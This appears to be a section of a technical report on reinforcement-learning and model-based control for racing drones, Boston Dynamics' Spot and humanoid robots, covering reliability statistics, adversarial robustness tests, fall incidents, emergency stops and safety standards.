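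On the real drone, the learned policy was both faster and statistically more reliable than the other controllers flown at full speed. The slowed-down tracking controller was even more reliable, but its advantage came from the thrust it left unused. Flying faster also reduced reliability for the hand-designed controllers, so these results do not fit a simple trade-off in which learning increases speed but reduces reliability.

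### A better objective

RL might have won because it is a better optimizer or because it was optimizing a better objective. Song and colleagues tested both explanations in simulation.

In the first experiment, RL was no better than MPC at optimizing MPC's tracking objective. The RL-trained network followed the trajectory less accurately than MPC in both simulators. It still completed a lap in 4.9 seconds in the nominal simulator, but both controllers failed in the realistic one.

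They then used the same RL algorithm to train one network to track the trajectory and another to make progress through the gates. Both were trained without domain randomization, so it could not explain any difference between them. In the realistic simulator, the tracking network failed, while the gate-progress network passed every gate. It also flew closer to the centres of the gates, which left more room for error. The advantage therefore came mainly from the objective. Standard MPC methods cannot optimize gate progress directly because they need a smoother and simpler cost function.

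Removing the planned trajectory improved performance but left engineers with less to inspect. With a plan, an engineer can check before take-off whether the drone will pass too close to a gate, and after a crash can compare the plan with the actual flight to see whether the planner or the controller was at fault. Song and colleagues mention this interpretability as one of the main reasons for separating planning from control. The gate-progress policy produces only the next thrust and rotation, so it provides no readable route to check.

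Engineers can still examine such a policy indirectly. During training, a second network estimates how much reward the drone can expect from each state. Song and colleagues plotted these estimates around a gate and found high values near a good flight path and low ones near the frame. The plot shows roughly what the policy has learned to avoid, but not why it gives a particular command.

### An answer from model predictive control

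*MPCC++* suggests that a model-based controller can be just as fast. Krinner and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the 2023 comparison, let the drone fly anywhere inside an imaginary tunnel that narrows at each gate. Because the tunnel keeps the drone away from the gate frames, the controller doesn't have to follow the central path closely and can cut through the corners of the gates. On the real drone, the controller averaged 5.38 seconds with 100 percent success. The RL figures in the same table, 5.35 seconds and 85 percent, are identical to those from 2023, so the team probably reused them rather than flying the two controllers side by side.

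This result supports the earlier finding about objectives, since the team kept MPC but changed its objective. They also added a correction for aerodynamic effects, based on flight data, but the controller still completed every run without it, in 5.41 seconds.

Krinner and colleagues prove that the ideal version of their controller stays in the tunnel. Each short plan has to end on a lap that the drone could repeat forever, so there is always a valid way to continue. But the real controller had to find a solution a hundred times a second, and a small error in the model could put the drone just outside the tunnel, where the original problem might have no solution. The team therefore replaced the hard walls with steep penalties for leaving the tunnel. They write that this had no practical effect on safety, and the drone never crashed, but the proof no longer strictly covers the version that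 flew. The evidence for its reliability on the real drone is ten runs, or 30 laps, which by the 3/N rule is too few to exclude a rate of one crash in every ten laps.

The controller also took considerable engineering effort. It ran on a desktop computer that sent commands to the drone by radio, and the team had to compensate for delays and handle cases where the optimizer found no solution. Some teams may prefer a network that trains in minutes and needs little computing power, even if it crashes more often.

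### Racing people in a laboratory

In June 2022, the Zurich team raced an RL policy against three professional pilots, Alex Vanover, Thomas Bitmatta and Marvin Schaepper, on a track Schaepper had designed. The policy's drone was more powerful than the one in the comparison with MPC and had a maximum thrust of 12 times its weight. It had completed all 15 of its laps on the split-S track and reached 108 km/h, even though an old battery lost much of its voltage on one run.

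The pilots had a week to practise, and could fly the same drone or their own similar ones. The policy set the best lap times, and its times varied much less than the pilots' did. However, Song and colleagues acknowledge that it had two advantages. It reacted with less delay, and it received near-perfect position data from a motion-capture system of 36 cameras in the hall, which measured the drone's position 400 times a second, while the pilots had to judge it from video. This data let the policy pass closer to the edges of the gates. The race therefore showed that the network could control a drone extremely well when it was given the drone's precise position.

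Swift, another system from the same laboratory, won races against champions in 2022 using onboard cameras and sensors. But its developers had used motion capture to train part of it, and TU Delft points out that they also controlled the hardware, the track and the conditions.

### From the camera to the motors in Abu Dhabi

The Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League removed most of these advantages in April 2025. The organizers supplied the drones, each with one forward-facing camera and a motion sensor, and did not let teams use external positioning or measure the track precisely. The winning system came from Delft University of Technology, and *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes it in detail.

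One network finds the gates in the camera image. Conventional software then calculates the drone's position from the corners of the gates and combines it with the motion sensor's readings. A second network, with three layers of 64 units, turns this estimate into commands for the four motors 500 times a second. Unlike the Zurich policy, it sends these commands without a low-level controller in between. When the motors are near their limits, a conventional low-level controller cannot always produce the full rotation that a network commands, and it is hard to predict which part of the command will fall short. Bahnam and colleagues argue that removing this hand-designed layer eliminated a source of unpredictability and allowed faster flight.

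The idea came from the European Space Agency, which wanted a small network that could guide spacecraft. According to ESA (2025), the networks first learned to copy mathematically optimal solutions. These networks worked in simulation but made real drones crash. More accurate models did not solve this, so the Delft team switched to reinforcement learning with widely varied physics.

During the competition, the team trained several networks with different balances between speed and caution. The most reliable one completed 88.4 percent of 43 flights, taking about 23 seconds for two laps. A faster one, M17, won the time trial for autonomous drones, although it completed only five of its seven flights. Seven flights are too few to measure the difference in reliability well, but Bahnam and colleagues report a clear trade-off between speed and robustness across their networks.

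The researchers' simulator predicted this trade-off poorly. Its lap times were accurate, but it showed success rates of around 90 percent for all the networks because it did not accurately model the errors in estimating the drone's position. Testers could not have relied on it to predict how often each network would crash.

Both of M17's crashes could be traced to its motion sensor. Hard manoeuvres and vibration pushed the acceleration beyond the sensor's 16g limit, and its readings became wildly wrong. The position estimate drifted, so the network steered according to the wrong position. The team added a check that compared the sensor's readings with a physical model of the drone and used the model's prediction when the two disagreed strongly. M17 completed two of four flights without this check and all three with it. Other crashes happened when a loose camera cable picked up interference,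 which corrupted up to 75 percent of the images in a flight.

The engineers could find these faults because the system still calculated an explicit position, which they could compare with the recorded images. The same crashes would have been harder to explain if they had started inside the control network. *SkyDreamer* (2025), also from Delft, addresses this problem with a system that uses a single learned policy from camera to motors but also produces readable estimates of the drone's position and speed during flight.

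### One win and one narrow loss

After winning the time trial, the Delft drone entered a knockout tournament and beat three former world champions of the Drone Champions League. It finished its first two races in 17.18 and 16.59 seconds, and neither opponent recorded a time. The result of the final is less clear because *MonoRace* lists no time for either the drone or the pilot, although a team member told ESA that the drone crossed the line first.

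The team member also said the team had fine-tuned the network between runs. M16, the network used in the semi-final and final, was a retrained version of M17. Retraining was sensible in a race, but it meant that M17's record did not strictly apply to M16.

In a race between four autonomous drones that same weekend, the Delft drone caught up with slower ones and flew into one of them because it could not detect other aircraft. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) describes a rival drone with separate planning and control modules. That drone won podium places in several categories but reached only 43.2 km/h in the time trial, whereas the Delft drone reached about 100 km/h on the competition track. The two systems differed in too many ways to attribute this gap to learned control alone.

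At the next championship, in January 2026, Minchan Kim, a human world champion, beat a drone from the Technology Innovation Institute's team, TII Racing, in a best-of-nine final, according to DroneDJ's *Humans vs. AI drones*. The score was 4–4 when the drone clipped a gate in the last race and failed to recover. TII Racing had set the fastest autonomous lap of the event, 12.032 seconds, ahead of Delft's 12.832. Delft won the main multi-drone race this time, so its system had presumably become better at avoiding other drones.

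A 5–4 result is little evidence of which side was better. DroneDJ also gives no details of TII's controller, so the loss is weak evidence about neural control in particular. The loss does illustrate that a small error can end a race at this speed, even for the fastest drone at the event.

### Tracks the policy has never seen

Most of these policies were trained for one known track. In *Environment as Policy*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2024) trained a policy on an oval track and tested it on six others, where it never completed a lap. A human pilot can usually complete a new track on the first attempt, though slowly.

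Green, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*, investigated why policies fail on unfamiliar tracks. They tested one policy on the figure-of-eight track it was trained on, with a gate added exactly on the route it already flew. The drone passed the new gate, then became unstable and crashed. Another policy turned the wrong way on a new track, apparently because the first turn on its training track had gone that way. Each policy seems to have memorized a trajectory, although its designers had given it none to follow.

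A policy like this can therefore have a good statistical record but become useless when someone moves the gates. The failure is also hard to foresee, since a spectator would not expect an extra gate on the same route to matter. Small changes may be less of a problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Quadrotor Racing with Random Obstacles* (2026) reports a policy that handles randomly placed obstacles and slightly displaced gates but fails on new layouts.

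Training on many tracks helps a policy fly unfamiliar ones. Wang and colleagues used a second learning program to keep changing the track so that it was neither too easy nor too hard. The resulting policy completed all six unfamiliar tracks in simulation, and also in reality, with nine laps on each. In simulation, it was slower on four of the tracks than policies trained specifically for them, and faster on the other two. It could also fly through gates moving at 0.6 metres per second, but its success rate fell to 31 percent when they moved at 0.75 metres per second.

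Green and colleagues, from the same laboratory, then tested this policy on a much broader set of computer-generated tracks, and it succeeded on only 2.4 percent of them. The earlier figure of 100 percent was correct for those six tracks but was a poor predictor of performance on unfamiliar tracks in general.

The researchers' own policy succeeded on 69.8 percent of the broader set, and a version that relied mainly on camera images succeeded on 60.8 percent. The policy trained on many tracks at once, and the software replaced a track when the policy stopped improving on it. The software generated new tracks by drawing a smooth closed curve and placing gates along it, so that every track was flyable. When the researchers placed the gates at random instead, the combined score for speed and success fell by half.

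On four standard tracks, the general policy flew on average 14.5 percent slower than policies trained for each track, so its laps took about 18 percent longer. Green and colleagues conclude that there is no strict trade-off between performance and generalization. This seems fair in comparison with earlier general policies, since theirs was both faster and more reliable than Wang's. But the specialized policies were still faster on their own tracks, and training the general policy further on a single track produced even faster laps. Green and colleagues also compare its simulated split-S lap of 5.42 seconds with 5.38 for *MPCC++*, but the second figure matches the average from real flights, so the near tie is only suggestive.

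*Strategizing at Speed* (2026) finds a similar pattern in races between several drones. A policy trained on four tracks still beat an MPC opponent on tracks it had not seen, though it performed slightly worse than policies trained for each track.

A policy that fails on three unfamiliar tracks in ten is good enough for research, and racing teams can train it further once they know the course. For uses where a crash could do serious harm, Green and colleagues call for better perception and a provably safe controller that can take over.

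## The Spot robot's part-learned walking controller

In the drones trained to make progress through the gates, a network replaced both the planned path and the controller that followed it. Boston Dynamics uses a network for less of the control in Spot, its four-legged inspection robot. Since a software release in 2024, a policy trained by reinforcement learning (RL) has handled part of Spot's stepping, while model predictive control (MPC) still works out the motion. Customers use Spot in factories, in arctic mines and at a nuclear plant that is being dismantled. According to Boston Dynamics' *Starting on the Right Foot with Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Spot robots had together walked more than 250,000 km by March 2024, so the new controller had to improve on one with a long record. The description of both controllers and the claims about their reliability come from the company.

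### Dozens of plans and one score

A walking robot's controller must set when each foot leaves the ground and when it lands. This is hard to optimize because a force can change gradually, but a foot is either on the ground or off it. If each of four feet can be up or down at ten moments, there are 2⁴⁰ possible schedules, or about a trillion. Patrizi, Rizzardo and colleagues (2026), in *RL-Augmented MPC for Non-Gaited Legged and Hybrid Locomotion*, note that optimizing over contacts is often too complex to do while the robot is moving. Many MPC controllers are therefore given the schedule and calculate only the motion to match.

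Spot's earlier controller got round this by trying several schedules. In less than a millisecond, it evaluated dozens of MPC solutions, each using a different pattern of steps that accounted for the robot's state and the terrain. A hand-built function scored each solution, and the robot followed the one with the highest score. If a foot slipped, a plan with a quick recovery step could score higher than one that kept the original steps.

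Boston Dynamics reports that this design gave a mean time between falls of "hundreds of hours", and names two drawbacks. Running so many optimizations in parallel used a lot of computing time and energy. Engineers also found it hard to change the scoring function to prevent a new kind of fall, because the change might make the robot perform worse in other situations.

A made-up example shows how that happens. Suppose a plan's score is its margin against slipping plus its margin against tripping. On a wet floor, long steps score 2 + 5 = 7 and short steps score 4 + 2 = 6, so the robot takes long steps and slips. An engineer doubles the weight on slipping, which changes the scores to 9 and 10, so the robot takes short steps and stays up. But on a certain staircase, long steps scored 3 + 6 = 9 and short steps 6 + 2 = 8 under the old weight. The new weight changes those scores to 12 and 14, so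 the robot switches to short steps there too and starts catching its feet on the stairs.

### What the network took over

Release 4.0 removed the parallel optimizations. A neural network now does the part of the job that was hard to program by hand, and the existing model-based controller still does the rest, which it already did well.

Boston Dynamics probably described the same division of work between the network and MPC in a patent application, *Robotic Step Timing and Sequencing Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The network receives the robot's state and the path it should follow, and produces the timing of the gait. According to further claims given in the examiner's report, which the website Prosecution Insights reproduces, this timing can include a contact sequence with target times for the steps, and MPC then computes where a foot should land or how the body should accelerate.

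The patent application dates from November 2023, four months before the company's post, but neither document says it describes the exact design in release 4.0. In May 2026 the examiner issued a final rejection after finding that earlier research already contained what 14 of the 20 claims describe. This finding has no bearing on whether the idea works.

One of the claims also covers how training begins. The network first learns to output step parameters close to a previous set, so it does not have to learn to walk from scratch. RL then improves it with MPC running inside the simulation. For the released policy, Boston Dynamics ran over a million simulations with random stair dimensions, ground friction and roughness. The reward favoured following navigation commands without falling or bumping into things. Customers receive the finished policy in a software update.

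### What the division keeps predictable

The optimizer comes after the network, so its constraints still apply to whatever timing the network produces. Boston Dynamics does not list Spot's constraints, but a common one for walking robots, which Kamohara, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RL-augmented Adaptive Model Predictive Control for Bipedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, use for each foot, is

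|F_sideways| ≤ μ F_down

where F is the force between foot and ground and μ is the friction coefficient. If a foot carries 200 newtons (N) and the controller assumes a μ of 0.5, no plan will push sideways with more than 100 N. This is a provable bound on the plan, provided the optimizer finds a valid solution. It is not a bound on what happens on the floor. If the floor is greasy and its real μ is 0.1, the foot slips at 20 N, although the plan has broken no rule.

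The bounds also cover only what engineers have written into the model. The MPC that Patrizi and colleagues use, for example, has no limits on joint torque. A network can also choose a timing for which the optimizer has no good solution. In their system, inserting a new step that starts almost immediately makes the robot react faster but raises the risk that the optimizer cannot satisfy its constraints in time.

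Engineers can still partly trace the cause of a failure. By recording the timing the network requested and the motion MPC planned from it, they can tell which half of the controller went wrong when a robot trips. Explaining why the network requested that timing is as hard as explaining the output of any other trained network. Spot's movements may also be easier to predict than those of a fully learned robot, because its stepping controllers still assume a periodic gait and people nearby can get used to a regular rhythm. However, no experiment with bystanders supports this.

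This division limits performance because, as Boston Dynamics acknowledges, the model's limitations largely apply to the whole system. A robot climbed boxes more than 70 cm high using an experimental controller that also combines a learned policy with a model but does not assume a periodic gait.

### A network before the optimizer or after it

Research on other robots gives measured results for this kind of combination, which Boston Dynamics has not published for Spot. Kamohara and colleagues simulated a small two-legged robot and let a network adjust three inputs to its MPC: the model of the robot's dynamics, the path of the swinging foot and the duration of each step. They ran 100 trials on each surface. On slippery ground the robot reached the end this often:

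| Lowest friction coefficient | MPC alone | MPC with learned adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.15 | 81% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 19% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 5% | 74% |

On stairs with 10 cm steps, the hybrid succeeded in 86 percent of trials and MPC alone in 1 percent. A network that controlled the joints directly succeeded in 15 percent, but it had trained on a simulator's standard rewards, and a more carefully trained one might have done far better. The robot had no cameras. When its toe hit a stair, the network lifted the foot up to 10 cm higher on its next step, and when the ground was slippery, it shortened the robot's stride. On easy ground the learned adjustments did not improve performance, which fits Boston Dynamics' account of where Spot needed help.

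Kamohara and colleagues contrast their arrangement with one in which the network adds a correction to the optimizer's output. Such a correction bypasses the constraints, because the optimizer has already finished. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Residual MPC*, built a controller of this second type for a 25 kg humanoid:

τ = τ_MPC + λa

Here τ is the torque sent to a leg joint, a is the network's correction and λ scales it. In simulation, when commanded to walk at 2.25 metres per second while turning, the robot collided with itself under MPC alone but stayed upright under the combined controller. The combined controller also handled uneven ground on which MPC alone quickly failed. Jeon and colleagues found that the network's torques generally opposed those of MPC, particularly just before a foot was due to touch down. An engineer can still read MPC's plan in such a system, but the robot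 may be doing something rather different, so the plan is less useful for explaining the robot's movements than it is in Spot.

Patrizi and colleagues' controller is the one most like Spot's patent application in how it divides the work between a learned network and MPC. The network decides when each foot lifts and how fast the body should move, and MPC carries this out. Unlike Spot's controllers, it can lift the feet without following a regular pattern. They trained it without domain randomization for robots of 50 to 120 kg, then ran it on the heaviest, a real machine with wheels on its legs. This probably worked because the same MPC ran in training and on the robot, and compensated for much of the difference between the two.

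### From simulation to the test fleet

Boston Dynamics put the learned policy through the same stages as every other change to Spot's software. Engineers first ran many simulations in parallel on increasingly difficult scenarios, for instance lowering the friction until the robot could no longer cross reliably. The policy had to improve on specific scenarios and perform no worse on hundreds of others that the old controller already handled. The second requirement directly checked for the problem that had made the scoring function hard to change. A learned policy needs this check too, because RL improves average performance over all the training conditions, and that average can rise while performance in some conditions gets worse.

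The company then deployed the policy to its test fleet of Spots. These robots run day and night, indoors and outdoors, on various stairs and floors and in simulated weather, for over 2,000 hours a week in total. When one falls, engineers try to recreate the fall in simulation. If they succeed, they add the scenario to either the training set or the set of tests and retrain the policy.

Retraining works only for falls that a physics simulator can reproduce, and Boston Dynamics describes it as protection against failures "already seen".

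### How long it takes to confirm fewer falls

Boston Dynamics reports that Spot is now "less likely to fall", both in its own fleet and at customers' sites, but gives no figure. In a short video, *Reinforcement Learning with Spot*, the company calls the robot "even more stable".

Suppose the old controller fell once every 200 hours. In 2,000 hours a week, the fleet would record about 10 falls. If the new controller falls 20 percent less often, it would record about 8. Falls are random, so the counts vary from week to week, and a count that averages n has a standard error of about √n. After w weeks under each controller, the expected difference is 10w − 8w = 2w falls, and its standard error is √(10w + 8w) = √(18w). A common convention requires a difference of two standard errors:

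2w = 2√(18w), so w = 18

The fleet would need to run each controller for 18 weeks, or 36,000 hours, and would record about 180 falls with the old one and 144 with the new one. Even then, the measured difference would be below the threshold about half the time by chance. The 3/N rule is for tests without failures, so it does not help determine which of these controllers falls less often.

The time needed depends heavily on the two assumptions. If the new controller halved the number of falls, two and a half weeks under each controller would be enough. If robots using the old controller fell only once every 800 hours, which still fits the description "hundreds of hours", confirming a 20 percent reduction would take 72 weeks under each. Boston Dynamics says that a policy is ready after thousands of hours of simulated and real running. A few thousand hours on real robots could reveal a large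 improvement or a serious deterioration, but would be unlikely to reveal a modest gain.

Retraining the controller also restarts the count. Engineers can pool results from successive versions if they assume that each is at least as good as the last, but the test should help establish whether that is true. Simulation partly solves this problem, since both controllers can attempt exactly the same staircase thousands of times. Customers' robots also provide far more hours of operation, but in uncontrolled conditions.

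### Searching for a disturbance that topples the robot

Fleet tests and random simulations estimate how often a robot falls in ordinary use, but they are much worse at finding a rare combination of small disturbances that always brings it down. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked for combinations that would topple ANYmal, a four-legged robot whose learned controllers have a reputation for staying upright.

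The researchers trained a second network, called an adversary, to make the robot fall. It received the same observations as the walking policy and lost a point for every moment the robot stayed up. Extra rewards for tilting the robot, shaking it and overloading its motors guided the early search. Reversing the walking policy's own reward did not work, because the adversary then learned to make the robot walk badly without falling. They also forced the adversary's output to change smoothly, so that it would resemble real disturbances.

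The adversary's first target was a simple policy on flat ground in simulation. Random pushes of up to 100 N in each direction, whether constant, changing or brief, caused no falls in 1,000 trials. The adversary, limited to the same force, made the robot fall every time. By the 3/N rule, 1,000 trials without a fall suggest a failure rate below 0.3 percent. That may well be right for random pushes, but it does not apply to deliberately timed ones.

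People were not much better than chance at finding the weakness. Shi and colleagues gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to use joysticks to knock over the simulated robot, and three succeeded. Their robots lasted 4 to 11.5 seconds on average before falling, compared with 1.4 seconds for an adversary restricted to a similar view and reaction speed.

The second target was a much tougher policy, which the winning team had used in a DARPA contest for underground robots. Here the adversary could change the speed commands by up to half a metre per second, shift the robot's perceived orientation by up to 3 degrees and, in simulation only, push the feet with 15 N. Destabilizing the robot took any two of these together. False orientation and hostile commands also destabilized the real robot on flat ground, and the researchers stopped the test just before it fell. The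 robot stayed up when the orientation error was limited to 2 degrees.

An error of 3 degrees is realistic, since ANYmal's own orientation estimate was off by almost that much on an ordinary indoor floor. But real errors, unlike those in the experiment, are not adjusted to the robot's movements to unbalance it, so the experiment does not show how often such a fall would happen by accident. Both policies were learned, so the results do not show whether a hand-designed controller such as MPC, which also relies on an orientation estimate, would have withstood the errors better.

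The researchers then retrained the tougher policy with a 5 percent chance of facing the adversary instead of random disturbances. New adversaries failed to topple the retrained robot, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees, and it followed its speed commands about as accurately as before. In an earlier trial, they had trained the simple policy only against pushes that came partly from one side, and a new adversary quickly toppled it with pushes from the other. Failing to find a way to topple the robot is therefore good evidence that it is stable, but not a proof like those for the collision-avoidance networks.

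### Spot without a model-based controller

Boston Dynamics also sells researchers direct access to Spot's motors. With it, the RAI Institute in Massachusetts ran what Miller, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot*, call the first fully learned control policy on the robot. Their network sets a target angle for each of the 12 joints 50 times a second, and a simple rule converts it into torque:

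torque = 60 × (target angle − actual angle) − 1.5 × joint speed

A resting joint 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) from its target receives 6 newton metres of torque. No optimizer checks the result for friction or balance.

On a running track, the policy sustained 5.2 metres per second, nearly 19 km/h, with all four feet off the ground at times. Spot's standard controller has a specified maximum of 1.6 metres per second, but a manufacturer may have good reasons to set a limit well below what the controller could do. The standard controller also has to climb stairs and work around people, whereas the RAI policy did not use Spot's cameras. This more than threefold difference therefore shows that the hardware can move much faster than the standard limit, but it is a poor measure of RL against MPC.

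Much of the speed came from a better simulator. Spot reached 3.7 metres per second with an earlier policy from the same team. The researchers recorded how the real robot moved under that policy, then used a search program to adjust eight numbers for joint friction and motor limits in the simulator until simulated and real movements had similar statistics. With a policy retrained in the corrected simulator, Spot ran at 5.2 metres per second. The simulator still left out the limits on Spot's power supply, and the real robot's legs swung forward more slowly than the simulated ones.

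Miller and colleagues also ran the robot over plexiglass covered in soapy water, where it recovered from slips and once stayed up after a knee hit the ground. They report no fall rate, so their policy and the standard controller can be compared on speed but not on reliability.

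## Humanoid robots with fully learned balance

Boston Dynamics kept a model-based controller in Spot to turn the network's timing into motion. Some developers of humanoid robots, like the RAI Institute in its work on Spot, have no optimizer to check the network's commands and let the network control balance alone. These humanoids can recover from situations that earlier ones could not, but they stand on two feet and often perform close to people.

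### From thousands of simulated robots to a real one

In *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the American company Figure describes how it trained its robot Figure 02 to walk. A simulator ran thousands of copies of the robot in parallel, producing years of practice in a few hours. The engineers used domain randomization and also subjected the copies to trips, slips and shoves. The reward favoured following the commanded speed, using little power and withstanding pushes. It also favoured movements that resembled human walking, because a policy might otherwise learn a strange gait.

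Figure's engineers then copied the network to real robots without further training, which roboticists call zero-shot transfer. *Real-World Humanoid Locomotion with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) had already reported such a transfer to a full-sized humanoid. On Figure 02, a faster feedback loop corrects the joint torques roughly a thousand or more times a second to compensate for errors in how the simulation models the motors. The company showed ten robots walking with the same network but gave no fall rate. It acknowledges that training in simulation guarantees success only on the simulated robots.

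He, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots*, provide measurements for a different skill. They trained the Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid 1.32 metres tall, to stand up after a fall. Their network controls 23 joints and receives the robot's tilt, rotation, joint positions and joint speeds, but no camera images. The training had two stages:

1. A first policy searched for any way to stand up. Its reward favoured height, an upright body and weight on the feet, with very little penalty for violent movement. It found a motion that took less than a second, which the researchers call "fast but unsafe".
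2. The researchers slowed this motion down to eight seconds and trained a second policy to imitate it. This policy started from thousands of different lying positions on varied ground, and it lost points for fast or jerky joint movements.

When they combined everything into one stage, the simulated robot never learned to stand up.

On the real G1, He and colleagues compared the second policy with the factory routine, which replayed a hand-made sequence of movements. Across six surfaces, from concrete to snow, the learned policy succeeded in 78.3 percent of attempts and the factory routine in 41.7 percent, which would fit 47 and 25 successes in 60 attempts each. The learned policy took about six seconds to stand up, and the factory routine nearly eleven. The factory routine worked on firm, flat concrete, but the robot's arms could get stuck between bumps on rougher surfaces, and the robot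 slipped on snow. A fixed replay is a fairly weak baseline, and a controller that replanned its motion might have done better.

Performance in simulation only roughly predicted these results. The final policy had succeeded in 95 percent of simulated attempts. Another version, trained with a simplified model of the robot's body shape, succeeded in 94 percent in simulation but failed all five real attempts on flat ground.

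Earlier humanoids could already walk, run and jump with model-based controllers, so the main advance from learning is in handling unplanned situations. Robots fell in 26 of 46 trials at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a US government contest, and needed human help after 25 of those falls, according to He and colleagues. A learned policy can push off the ground with whatever part of the body is touching it. *HiFAR* (2025) reports that a robot got up in all 40 attempts, half of them starting face down, although 40 successes are still consistent with a failure rate of 7 percent. The robot in *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) stayed on its feet after its motors produced no torque for half a second.

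### The G1 that struck a man in the nose

In February 2026 a video circulated of a G1 losing its balance in front of a crowd in China. According to Futurism, a man who appeared to be the operator tried to stop the robot from tipping over. When it hit the ground, it thrashed its limbs and struck him in the nose, which left him bleeding. The footage does not show which program was controlling the robot or what commands it had received.

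The explanation that spread with the video came from Eren Chen, who wrote on X on 18 February that Unitree's robot "is trained to do whatever it takes to stand up after a fall". Chen says he works for Booster Robotics, a competing maker of humanoids, so he presumably has not seen the robot's training code. Futurism found his explanation plausible because other fallen G1s often thrash too, though not always.

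Published descriptions of the G1 give some reason for doubt. A paper by He and colleagues from early 2025 and *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy* from that November both describe the factory's recovery routine as a fixed sequence of joint positions, with no learning. Unitree may have replaced it since, or the performers may have installed their own software. A learned balance policy may also have kept running after the fall. If its training never included lying on the ground, it might have responded with large, useless corrections, even though nobody had rewarded it for getting up. The robot's logs could settle the question by showing which program was active and what it commanded.

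Even if Chen is wrong about this robot, the mechanism he describes is real. Suppose engineers score the ten seconds after each simulated fall with a two-term reward:

R = (seconds spent standing) − 0.1 × (effort)

A robot that thrashes might stand up in one second with an effort of 20, and score 9 − 2 = 7. A robot that draws in its limbs and then rises carefully might take six seconds with an effort of 5, and score 4 − 0.5 = 3.5. Training would therefore favour thrashing. The reward neither encourages nor penalises hitting a bystander.

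Adding a penalty P for hitting a person may not be enough. Suppose someone is within reach in one of every ten simulated falls, and thrashing hits that person half the time. The penalty then lowers the average score for thrashing by 0.05P, so the careful motion scores higher only if P exceeds 70. If the simulator contains no people, the penalty never applies. Limiting limb speed avoids this problem because it doesn't require simulated bystanders. The second stage of He and colleagues' training discouraged fast movement, mainly to make the policy work on real hardware. Their robot still sometimes raised its hands unnaturally for balance, which they attribute to a reward that did not fully specify the task.

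Other incidents in 2026 provide even less evidence about learned control. According to the AI Incident Database, a G1 allegedly kicked a boy in the stomach at a show in Xinjiang in June. OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026) reports that a Unitree robot performing martial arts kicked a five-year-old girl in the face, and that she lost four teeth. Neither entry establishes a technical cause. Khaama Press likewise reports no announced cause for a robot that kicked a remote control out of its engineer's hands. A kick need not result from a faulty policy. *Elon Musk laughs as rival Chinese humanoid robot kicks its teleoperator* (Lam, 2025) describes a December 2025 video in which a G1 was copying the movements of a man in a motion-capture suit and hit him when it copied his kick.

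### Why a stop button is not enough

An emergency stop can cut the power to a factory arm bolted to the floor, and the arm comes to rest. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* points out that cutting the power to a walking humanoid makes it fall, which may be more dangerous than whatever prompted the stop.

A rough calculation shows how little time there is. If the robot behaves like a rigid rod of length L standing on one end, a small initial lean θ₀ grows as

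θ(t) = θ₀ cosh(t/τ), where τ = √(2L/3g)

and g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a rod as tall as the G1, τ is 0.3 seconds, so a lean of 2 degrees grows to about 28 degrees within one second. The top of the rod reaches the floor at about 6 metres per second, or 22 km/h. A real robot's knees would probably buckle, which changes the numbers, but 40 kg of machinery would still come down near anyone standing beside it.

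Locking the joints doesn't solve the problem either. Robotics & Automation News (2026) reports that a new Chinese standard requires a humanoid that loses contact with its control system to enter a safe state, for instance by freezing in place or slowly lowering its arms. In Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue*, a researcher calls for a physical emergency brake. Both ideas suit a robot standing squarely on two feet, but a robot that freezes in mid-stride falls over.

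A humanoid therefore needs a controlled way to stop, such as taking another step and then kneeling. This requires power, working sensors and a controller that can still balance the robot, but someone may have pressed the emergency stop button because the controller was misbehaving. A separate, simpler controller could take over, but it would have to work from whatever posture the robot was in. According to Tech Briefs, Melonee Wise of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics told a trade show that the industry lacked even a basic red button to stop a robot.

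A robot is easier to stop safely once it is on the ground, because it can't fall any further. Cutting power to the fallen G1 would have stopped its motors without causing another fall, though perhaps too late to prevent the first blow. A robot could cut motor power automatically when its tilt sensor detects that it is lying down, then wait for a person's permission before getting up. This would give up some of the independence that learned recovery provides.

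### The draft standard for balancing robots

Existing safety standards leave a gap for humanoid robots in factories. The British standards body BSI explains that the standard for industrial robots does not cover the risks of moving around, the one for driverless trucks excludes machines that must actively balance, and the one for service robots does not apply in factories. ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap for industrial robots, legged or wheeled, that could become unstable without power.

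ISO 25785-1, a planned safety standard for humanoid robots, had reached the committee-draft stage by June 2026, when the International Organization for Standardization listed consultation on the draft as under way. Carole Franklin, director of standards development at the American trade association A3, said the project began in May 2025 and involves more than 120 experts from 17 countries, with publication planned for around May 2028, according to ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*. The Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *prSRPS EN ISO 25785-1* (2026) lists an identical European version connected with the EU's machinery law.

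According to ISO's summary, the standard will set safety requirements for all significant hazards, in intended use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse. Franklin names falling after a loss of power as one of the new hazards the standard must address. The summary does not specify how a robot should respond to an emergency stop or how hard it may fall. A second part will cover integrating these robots into particular workplaces.

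The standard would probably not have applied to the G1's performance in front of a crowd. It covers only workplaces that bar or restrict public access, and excludes robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control. Compliance will be voluntary unless customers or regulators demand it.

### Limiting how fast a robot may approach

A control barrier function is a mathematical way to keep a robot away from people and obstacles. Engineers define a quantity h that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the boundary of danger. For a robot near a pillar, h can be the gap between them. The controller must then satisfy

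dh/dt ≥ −αh

where dh/dt is the rate at which the gap changes and α is a positive constant. With α set to 1 per second, a robot 2 metres from the pillar may approach at up to 2 metres per second. At half a metre, the limit is half a metre per second, and at the boundary the robot may not approach at all. The gap can shrink, but it stays at or above h(0)e^(−αt), which never reaches zero.

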